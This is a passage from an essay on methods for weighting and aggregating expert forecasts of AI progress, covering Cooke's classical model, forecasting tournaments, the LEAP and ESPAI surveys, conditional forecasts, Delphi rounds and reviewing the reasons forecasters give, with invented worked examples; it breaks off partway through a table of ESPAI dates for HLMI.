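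Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of independent events, each with a 30% chance of happening. One always says 30% and the other always says 50%, so their expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25. After four questions, the worse forecaster has the better score 35% of the time. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 80 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers who can afford it to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

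### Cooke's classical model

In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published the classical model, a method for weighting experts by their track records. It needs far fewer questions than a tournament because the experts answer with ranges, which give more information than a single yes-or-no probability.

The analyst first collects perhaps 10 or 20 numerical questions from the experts' own field whose answers she knows and they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked for a model's score on some test might say 20, 30 and 50.

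The next step is the calibration score. An expert's three values create four ranges, and over many questions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. With *N* questions, expected shares *pᵢ* and observed shares *sᵢ*, the analyst calculates:

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large through bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the expert's ranges fit the answers well, and a score near 0 means luck can't plausibly explain the misses.

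An expert who gives enormous ranges could be well calibrated and still be useless. The information score measures how narrow the ranges are. The analyst chooses an interval wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer. If *rᵢ* is the share of that interval taken up by an expert's range *i*, the information score for one question is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*), and the analyst averages it over all the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the interval scores zero.

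Finally, the analyst multiplies the two scores. Here are three invented experts who answered 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert's information score comes from one typical answer.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Typical answer | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 20, 30, 50 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
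| Max | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 28, 30, 33 | 0.006 | 2.40 | 0.01 |
| Nina | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 10, 40, 80 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Max's ranges are by far the narrowest, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when he should have expected two. The model gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, Max drops out, Lena gets 81% of the weight and Nina gets 19%. If Lena puts the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 30%, Nina at 60% and Max at 90%, the weighted forecast is 36%, compared with 60% under equal weights.

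In the full version, the analyst tries several cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined forecast does best on the questions with known answers.

### The dispute over out-of-sample tests

Testing weights and a cut-off on the same questions used to choose them is bound to make the method look better than it is. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the classical model since 2006. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 when tested on the questions used to set the weights.

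Colson and Cooke then set the weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But the score they used was calibration multiplied by information, which is higher for narrower forecasts. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, and performance weights scored higher overall because their combined forecasts were much narrower.

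Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised the out-of-sample problem in 2008. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others and tested them on the one left out. He found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased against his method. If an expert got one question badly wrong, leaving it out improves her record, so she gets extra weight on the question she got wrong.

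Cooke's objection seems right, but it doesn't show that performance weights help with the questions people care about. Both sides ran their tests on questions whose answers the analyst already knew, because forecasts of the real target, such as the chance of an eruption, can rarely be checked in time. Equal weights are also better calibrated, which is a strong argument for using them to forecast dates of HLMI, where overconfidence is a bigger danger than vagueness.

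The classical model wouldn't work for ESPAI because each respondent forecasts only about four tasks, most people take part once, and the published answers are anonymous. LEAP suits it much better because the same panelists return every month and give ranges as well as medians.

### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 172 questions, and 38 of them have known outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups of participants underestimated progress on all four AI benchmarks that have settled:

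| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

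Across all the settled questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so this table alone is not a good reason to give the experts more weight. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain.

The experts' better results on AI call for some caution, because optimism may have helped them as much as knowledge did. The experts on climate and on AI were different people, but both groups were more optimistic about their field's technology than the superforecasters were, and on two climate questions the experts' forecasts were less accurate. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen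 made with renewable electricity, which they expected to fall to $3.50 a kilogram but which stayed at $7.50.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing the right group would have. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But it didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat that rule either, nor did they beat one that assumed nothing would change.

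### LEAP's early results

In late 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

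The miss is real, but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.2 got its score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's organisers keep changing the problems, so the same model might do worse on another set. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless of results on later sets.

A reader also commented that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When LEAP asked the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. If the 15 problems were a random sample of such problems, the 95% Wilson interval for five out of 15 would run from 15%, barely above the experts' 14%, to 58%.

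In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters predicted how long the software tasks that AI models can complete would become. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

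This forecast hasn't failed yet, because the question stays open until 31 December. But the record had doubled in less than three weeks, and the experts' median implies a further rise of only about a tenth in almost eight months. The survey closed on 11 May, so a few panelists may have seen the Mythos result before they answered, and scoring everyone alike would reward any who had for answering late.

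### ESPAI's milestones

The 2016 ESPAI gives the longest record because it asked about 32 narrow tasks as well as HLMI. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked which of these tasks AI had publicly accomplished by February 2023. The survey defined a task as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so he allowed a year for this. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, and the median forecasts implied about nine.

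| Task | Median date for an even chance | Levermore's verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Met |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not met |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | 2026 | Met |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | Met |
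| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | Not met |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | Not met |

Nine and ten are close only because large errors cancelled out. AI accomplished six of the ten completed tasks at least three years before 2026, the year by which the experts had given them an even chance. Most of these six involved language or code. Four other tasks, folding laundry and three involving video games, were overdue.

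Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the median forecasts. The score would have been 0.26 if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. He concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate.

Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Compared with that, the experts' views about which tasks would come first barely improved their score. Levermore suspected that his method had penalised the experts, because it rounded most of their forecasts down to 10% or 50%, but interpolating between their answers also gives 0.22. Their ordering did have some value, since shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gives a worse average score of 0.27.

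The verdicts are also open to dispute. Levermore first calculated 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks after readers objected. He thought the true number of accomplished tasks could be from 7 to 15. The survey asked what a laboratory *could* do, which is hard to judge for tasks that hardly anyone was attempting, such as winning at Angry Birds. In the comments on his post, he guessed that if the top laboratories had tried four of the unmet game and robot tasks, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two.

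Later respondents seem to have done worse. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 of the forecasts had moved later. One commenter on Levermore's post complained that people surveyed in 2022 gave dates about five years away for several tasks that ChatGPT accomplished within months, and for at least one that AI had clearly accomplished already. The commenter suspected that the 2016 group had just been lucky. Respondents may also have held AI to a stricter standard than the commenter did, but this seems unlikely to explain all the late dates.

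The mathematics forecasts now look far too late. The Olympiad result came in 2025, which was 26 years before the median forecast date for the Putnam. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Amid news of AI-proved theorems, the author thought the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous. Even an ambiguous case is remarkable, because the median expert in 2016 didn't expect AI to have an even chance of doing such work routinely until 2066.

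### From slow benchmarks to a slow date for AGI

There is some evidence that experts who underestimated progress on benchmarks are also underestimating progress toward AGI, but it is weaker than a list of missed forecasts suggests.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the experts' dates for HLMI are too late. If the dates are too late, she expects experts to underestimate progress on a given benchmark 80% of the time. If the dates are about right, she still expects this 50% of the time, because companies train their models to do well on popular tests. One underestimate raises her probability that the dates are too late from 50% to 62%. Counting the tournament's four AI questions as independent evidence would raise it to 87%. But improvements in language models drove all four results, so the right figure is probably much closer to 62%.

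Benchmarks also measure something narrower than HLMI or AGI. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on the slowest task rather than the average one. On that view, it matters more that the laundry robot is later than the 2016 respondents predicted than that Python code came earlier, and their record is no clear reason to move their HLMI date earlier.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 tested the link between benchmarks and timelines more directly. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the 421 participants came mostly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks, seven percentage points too high for another, and 13 and 20 points too low for the remaining two.

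Participants who gave early dates for HLMI predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who gave late dates, so the benchmark results don't show whose HLMI dates are right. People with late dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades, because she doubts that the benchmarks capture what matters.

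The participants greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is a broader measure than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI thinks that explains only part of the error. The high revenue is better evidence than any benchmark that AI became useful faster than expected, but it doesn't show that AI is close to automating every task.

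Some forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, predicted faster progress in 2025 than happened. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Readers who adjust expert forecasts for underestimating progress should also adjust for overestimates like this one.

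The size of any correction is also unclear. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a forecast wait of five years turned out to be a few weeks. Applying the same ratio to LEAP's median date for AGI would put AGI in 2026, so the ratio can't carry over. A modest shift towards earlier dates is reasonable, particularly for office work and programming, but the settled questions aren't enough to determine how many years it should be.

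### Whether experts can forecast AI at all

A more basic objection is that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future, so there is no skill to weigh them by. People usually become good at judgments they make often and can check quickly, but nobody has ever seen HLMI arrive.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey at least shows what researchers believe, and that policy has to rest on somebody's guesses anyway. She accepts that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better, and says the survey's numbers should often prompt closer study rather than direct action.

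Someone has to guess, but we still need a reason to ask AI researchers in particular. The tournament provides some evidence for relying on experts. Its experts and superforecasters were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Experts therefore have some basis for forecasts a few years ahead.

The objection is much stronger for forecasts decades ahead. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions did not correlate significantly with their views about catastrophic risks by 2100. If the most accurate participants had leaned one way, we would have had a reason to trust that side more.

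Uncertainty about the future of AI is a good reason to distrust narrow ranges and large differences in weight, but a poor reason to ignore experts' answers. One commenter on Levermore's post went further, arguing that if Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says "I don't know" about the future of AI, then nobody knows. But forecasters give probabilities because they don't know what will happen. Someone who gives HLMI by 2040 a 40% chance is also saying that she doesn't know whether it will arrive by then.

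### Spotting skill before the outcome is known

An analyst who can't wait until 2040 needs signs of skill that appear sooner. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the measures that researchers have tried into five groups, listed roughly from the most to the least closely related to accuracy:

- accuracy on questions that have already settled
- closeness to other people's forecasts
- behaviour, such as how often people update and by how much
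- results of psychological tests, such as tests of reasoning with numbers
- expertise, including qualifications, publications and tests of knowledge

Expertise comes last in this ranking, although most AI surveys use it to choose participants. Much of the evidence for the ranking comes from tournaments whose questions were settled within months, so it may not hold for forecasts over decades.

Analysts can measure closeness to the crowd with a *proxy score*, which is the Brier score with the crowd's average in place of the outcome. If the crowd's average is 40%, someone who says 35% scores 0.0025 and someone who says 90% scores 0.25. This works when people's errors are mostly independent, because the errors then cancel in the average. The average is then close to the best available forecast, so people who are far from it are probably also far from the truth.

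If people share an error, the method rewards those who share it most fully. Suppose five people give HLMI by 2040 chances of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 90%. Their average is 40%, and the last person has by far the worst proxy score because her forecast is furthest from that average. Dropping her lowers the combined forecast to 27.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about HLMI.

The Olympiad question shows how proxy scores could mislead. Superforecasters collectively gave the result a 2.3% chance. A superforecaster who said 50% in 2022 would have had one of the group's worst proxy scores but, three years later, one of its best Brier scores.

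*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament used a related method, reciprocal scoring, for its long-run questions. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This gives them an incentive to take distant questions seriously, but forecasters with good reasons to think the other group is wrong score higher by leaving those reasons out of their forecast.

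Checking answers for consistency avoids this circularity, because the analyst doesn't need to know the outcome or the crowd's opinion. In 2023, Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers from 206 people who had given a later date a lower probability than an earlier one. The probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. An organiser could also ask the same person about a broad event and a narrower one it contains. Someone who fails such checks deserves less weight, but passing them is only weak evidence of accuracy, because consistent answers can still be wrong by 30 years.

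### How much weight to give a record

For most AI surveys, equal weights should remain the default, with performance weights as an extra row in the sensitivity table. An analyst who has only a dozen or so settled questions can also average the two results. For Lena, Nina and Max, the classical model gives 36% and equal weights give 60%, so the average is 48%. The analyst can move closer to the performance-weighted figure the more settled questions there are and the more they resemble the one being forecast.

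An analyst should first check whether the weights could change the combined forecast. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave median dates for AGI only three years apart, so shifting weight from one group to the other would hardly move the combined date. Weights within a group can matter much more. On the programming benchmark, the median expert expected a score of 33% by 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%.

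## Weighing answers by the reasons given

Nobody has a track record of forecasting HLMI, but many surveys also collect the reasons behind each forecast. An analyst can often check those reasons long before the forecast itself can be checked, because they depend on claims about what AI can do now or will be able to do in the next few years.

In a hypothetical survey, ten experts estimate the chance that AI will run a whole research project unaided by 2032. Six say 10%, and all six write that AI systems lose track of any job that takes longer than a day. The other four say 50%. A year later, several systems complete week-long jobs.

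The mean of 26% is now out of date, because six of the ten relied on a premise that has failed. But deleting the six to get 50% is also wrong, because they may have had other reasons for doubt. Two of them, Omar and Petra, gave the same forecast and the same reason, yet they disagree about what follows if the premise fails:

| Expert | Chance the premise is true | Chance of the event if it is true | Chance of the event if it is false | Original forecast |
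|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 90% | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Petra | 90% | 9% | 19% | 10% |

Omar should now say 55%. Petra should say only 19%, because she also doubts that AI can choose questions worth studying. That doubt is still relevant, and deleting her answer would discard it.

The analyst should also question the other four again. Suppose one of them had given the premise a 20% chance of being true, and the event only a 10% chance if it was. Her estimate should now rise from 50% to 60%. If instead all four had already assumed the premise was false, they would stay at 50%, and if the six now answer 55%, 40%, 30%, 19%, 16% and 10%, the new mean for all ten is 37%.

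### A procedure for reading rationales

1. Identify the event the respondent had in mind.
2. List the premises that the forecast depends on.
3. Group respondents who rely on the same argument.
4. Check each premise against current evidence.
5. Where a premise has failed, ask again.

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems is a good one to practise on. It asked when AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of these seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which has been solved so far. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered the survey wave that included this question. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

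Part of that disagreement is about what counts as the event. People with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while people with low forecasts read "substantially assist" more strictly. Many in the low group also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and that the only award so far took more than seven, so they were at least partly forecasting when a committee would act.

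Another question in the same wave asked panelists to forecast what percentage of scientific papers in 2030 would count as "AI-engaged" based on their abstracts. Some gave low figures because they expected AI to become so common that scientists would stop mentioning it. An analyst who saw only the figures would have mistaken these panelists for sceptics. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many participants had misinterpreted it.

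The premises behind the Millennium Prize forecasts need different kinds of checks. Several people with low forecasts noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. That premise no longer holds, since GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set by September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A related premise, that prize problems require new concepts and benchmark problems don't, could still be true.

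Low forecasters also cited the base rate of one solution in 25 years. That rate is correct, but it justifies less pessimism than they may have thought. If solutions kept arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more would be about 18% within five years and 45% within 15. The requirement that AI contribute to the solution lowers these figures, though AI might also raise them by speeding up the work.

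Forecasters with high estimates often relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind. He expected his company and a group of mathematicians to solve one of the problems, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, within about 18 months. That period ended in mid-2026, so survey organizers should ask anyone who gave the statement a lot of weight what they think now. They should check these forecasters' premises as well as those of the people who turned out too cautious.

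### Grouping people by argument

Grouping answers by the reasons given shows how many separate lines of thought support a forecast. If six people repeat an argument from the same article, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the article itself. But giving each argument equal weight would be a mistake, because one person with an eccentric argument would count as much as 60 colleagues who share a view. In the invented survey, equal weighting would give 30%, the midpoint of 10% and 50%, which is no better justified than 26%.

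LEAP's summaries attribute arguments to "many", "several" or "a few" respondents, so a reader can't tell how much of the 20% forecast for 2030 depended on the FrontierMath scores. Publishing the number of respondents who used each argument, along with their median forecast, would help.

The organisers have also turned some written answers into new questions. In the first wave, they asked panelists to describe the cognitive limitations of current AI in their own words, then sorted the replies into seven groups, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, they asked what share of the panel would still consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030. This let panelists respond to limitations they hadn't thought of themselves.

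People can also agree on a number for incompatible reasons. In LEAP's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed AI companies' high valuations and rapid construction of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without a larger workforce. Even if the two groups' forecasts match today, a stock market crash would make them diverge, because it would confirm the first group's view and surprise the second.

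The last step, asking again, is easiest to plan when organisers know that a test of the premise is coming. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Participants predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology. After learning the results, they gave their views on biological risk again, so the organisers could see how much the results had changed each person's mind.

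### The reasons behind 20 of 25

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through the research literature, eight through conference workshops, and ten through referrals and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

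Twenty of the researchers interviewed named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks (61% to 91% of the field, if the sample had been random). In 18 interviews, the researcher worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Someone can hold either view while thinking that rapid automation is unlikely, so the count of 20 is not a forecast that it will happen soon.

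Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 20 named the risk as one of the most severe and urgent, and 16 doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints, so at least 11 did both. Anyone who used the 20 as evidence for an early date would wrongly count those 11 as support.

The researchers largely agreed about the first steps. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming, then gradually take on more of the research. They disagreed about what would happen once AI could develop other AI without help. Fifteen distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas for them, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for machines. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

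Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new concepts. Only some of their explanations for the split provide evidence about AI. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. That is evidence, although outsiders can't easily check it. Other explanations concerned social pressure. An academic said that raising such scenarios could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and sceptics said that companies exaggerate to please investors. These are reasons to trust both groups' stated confidence a little less, but they don't show that either group is wrong.

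The interviewers also asked what evidence would change people's minds, which few questionnaires do. One professor's answer was a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in fields they hadn't been trained on. A frontier-company researcher was watching for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, which he or she thought might take five more doublings at about four months each, or until spring 2027. Survey organisers can use such answers to decide when to follow up and with whom.

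### Conditional forecasts

Interviewees can name a milestone without saying how much it would change their forecast. Interviewers can find out by asking for conditional forecasts, meaning the chance of the main event if the milestone is reached and, ideally, also the chance if it isn't.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of this method, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters gave forecasts that depended on hypothetical results of AI evaluations. They estimated, for example, the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, but "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI did better than human researchers on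 month-long projects.

The 18% is probably the superforecasters' median, which would have risen from 8%. It could also be the median for all 18 participants, which would have started somewhere between 8% and 20%. It can't be the experts' median, since that would be a fall from 20%. Anyone who repeats the figure should say that the Safety Report doesn't specify whose it is.

If it does belong to the superforecasters, it also limits how likely they can think the milestone is. A forecaster's overall probability must satisfy:

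P(event) = P(milestone) × P(event if milestone) + P(no milestone) × P(event if no milestone)

Someone who gives the event an 8% chance overall, and an 18% chance if AI reaches the milestone, can't give the milestone more than 8/18, or about 44%. That maximum assumes the event is impossible without the milestone. The limit is exact for one person but approximate for group medians.

It is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters would agree with the experts once AI reached the milestone, because 18% is so close to 20%. But the experts would probably raise their forecast too. To find where the disagreement lies, we need both conditional forecasts from both sides. Three invented forecasters show why:

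| Forecaster | Chance of the milestone | Six years' progress in two, if reached | If not reached | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin | 50% | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Rosa | 12.5% | 36% | 4% | 8% |
| Sven | 50% | 12% | 4% | 8% |

Rosa and Sven both say 8%, but they disagree with Quentin about different things. Rosa doubts that AI will manage month-long projects. If it does, she and Quentin will both say 36%. Sven and Quentin think this milestone is equally likely, but Sven expects other bottlenecks, such as how long it takes to find out whether a new algorithm works. If AI reaches the milestone, the gap between Sven's and Quentin's forecasts will grow from 12 percentage points to 24. Better evaluations of AI would help to settle Rosa's dispute with Quentin, and research on the bottlenecks would help to settle Sven's.

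The same division helps with forecasts about the economy. A 2025–26 study of economists and AI experts separates how far AI will progress from what would then happen to growth, productivity, employment and inequality. Someone who expects little growth may doubt the technology, or may expect powerful technology that companies are slow to adopt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster gives slow adoption as the reason for his low forecast for self-driving cars. He says operators have to deal with regulations city by city, and he compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. News of a better driving system should therefore change his forecast much less than news of a national licence.

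A milestone is useful only if people disagree about its likelihood or its consequences. Most benchmark scores probably don't meet this condition in disputes about HLMI, since Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI early predicted the 2025 scores about as well as people who expected it late. Conditional forecasts also don't measure what the milestone itself would cause. A world where AI completes month-long projects by 2028 is probably also one where companies have more money and computing power, and a forecaster should allow for that.

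### Delphi rounds: accuracy or only agreement

Participants in a Delphi study answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and a summary of the reasons for them. Anonymity keeps them from deferring to the most famous participant. If someone points out that the prize rules add two years, everyone can use that fact in the next round.

Answers usually move closer together, and it is easy to mistake this for an improvement. Suppose five people give an event chances of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and it happens. Their average Brier score is 0.38. If they had first all moved to the group's mean of 40%, without learning anything, each would have scored 0.36. The average score always improves when people move to the mean, whether or not the event happens, because:

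average squared error = squared error of the mean + variance of the answers

Agreement among experts removes the variance in their answers but does not change the error of the mean. A fair test of whether exchanging reasons improves accuracy therefore compares the final-round answers with the mean or median answer of people who never exchanged reasons.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments of this kind in 1999 and found that in most of them, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers. This is evidence that the exchange can help, but many of the experiments used students and questions whose answers the researchers already knew. A group can correct a wrong fact about today's robots much more easily than a shared mistake about the 2040s. Exchanging reasons also makes people's errors more alike, so the final answers are less independent than the first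 ones.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave participants stronger motives to explain their reasoning. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, it had four stages of deliberation and rewarded written reasons that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. Experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate on the settled questions, but this doesn't show whether the discussion helped, because both groups took part in it. To find out, an analyst would have to score each person's forecasts from before and after the discussion.

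### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and decide in advance which observations would favour each side. This suits AI forecasts because participants only have to identify the right test, which is easier than agreeing on the forecast itself.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

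The participants discovered that they disagreed less about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harms could occur and how severe they would be, which averaging 20% and 0.12% would have hidden. The study suggests that exchanging reasons can be worthwhile without producing agreement, but also that events before 2030 won't settle some disagreements.

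### The analyst's own preferences

An analyst who weighs reasons may favour the ones she already agrees with. She might check the sceptics' premises carefully and accept the optimists' without checking, or take a short answer from someone she disagrees with as a sign of shallow thought. The weighted forecast would then reflect her own opinion rather than the experts'.

Even careful researchers have to make choices that change the result. In their abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected the most capable research systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In the detailed results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, while others gave more nuanced answers or expected public release. Both counts come from the same interviews, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers treated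 conditional and nuanced answers.

One author developed the interview categories alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Claude classified the transcripts for the charts of participants' positions, and its maker, Anthropic, was one of the companies whose staff took part. The sample prompt included the type of organisation each participant belonged to, although one of the study's main findings is a split between organisations. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but removing the label would have been a simple precaution.

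Summaries can provoke similar complaints. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP panelists' views on when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views and that the institute's blog post had left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because its business is superforecasting and it supplied LEAP's superforecasters. But readers can easily check its complaint against the full report, which is a good reason to publish rationales along with the summary.

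Blind rating makes favouritism harder. Before anyone reads the rationales, the organisers write down their criteria for a good reason, such as addressing the event asked about and making claims that others can check. They then remove names, employers and forecasts from the rationales, and at least two people rate each one separately. Blinding is never perfect, because a phrase like "this is decades away" reveals the forecast.

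Raters should also report how far they agree beyond chance. Suppose two people read 100 rationales and judge whether each one relies on a certain premise. Both say yes to 30, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 30 at random, they would still have agreed on about 58 (0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible: (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. That is much less impressive than 80% and suggests that the category needs a better definition.

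LEAP uses both people and language models to judge rationales, and awards prizes for the best. It keeps the criteria secret so that participants can't write to please the judges, but this also stops outsiders from checking the judges for bias. One possible bias is towards longer rationales. Nearly half of superforecasters' rationales are longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of experts'. A judge who likes detail would therefore tend to favour superforecasters, even though someone with a decisive piece of knowledge may need only one sentence.

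The simplest safeguard is to print the unweighted result next to the weighted one. In the invented survey of ten experts, the unweighted mean after the second round was 37%. Doubling the weight of the four optimists raises it to 41%, and doubling the weight of the other six lowers it to 34%. Even weighting this strong moves the forecast by only three or four points, whereas asking the experts again moved it by 11. An analyst with limited time should focus on finding failed premises and going back to the people who relied on them, and should use weights sparingly. She should also multiply each expert's probabilities for the premises before averaging across experts, because the majority views on separate premises can contradict the majority view on the conclusion.

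## Updating an old result and reporting it

Analysts can rarely question a survey's respondents again, so they either wait for the organisers' next round and work out what changed, or adjust the old result using their own judgment. ESPAI is the longest series to practise on, because AI Impacts has kept almost all of the questions the same between rounds.

### Four dates for HLMI

| When people answered | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
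|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
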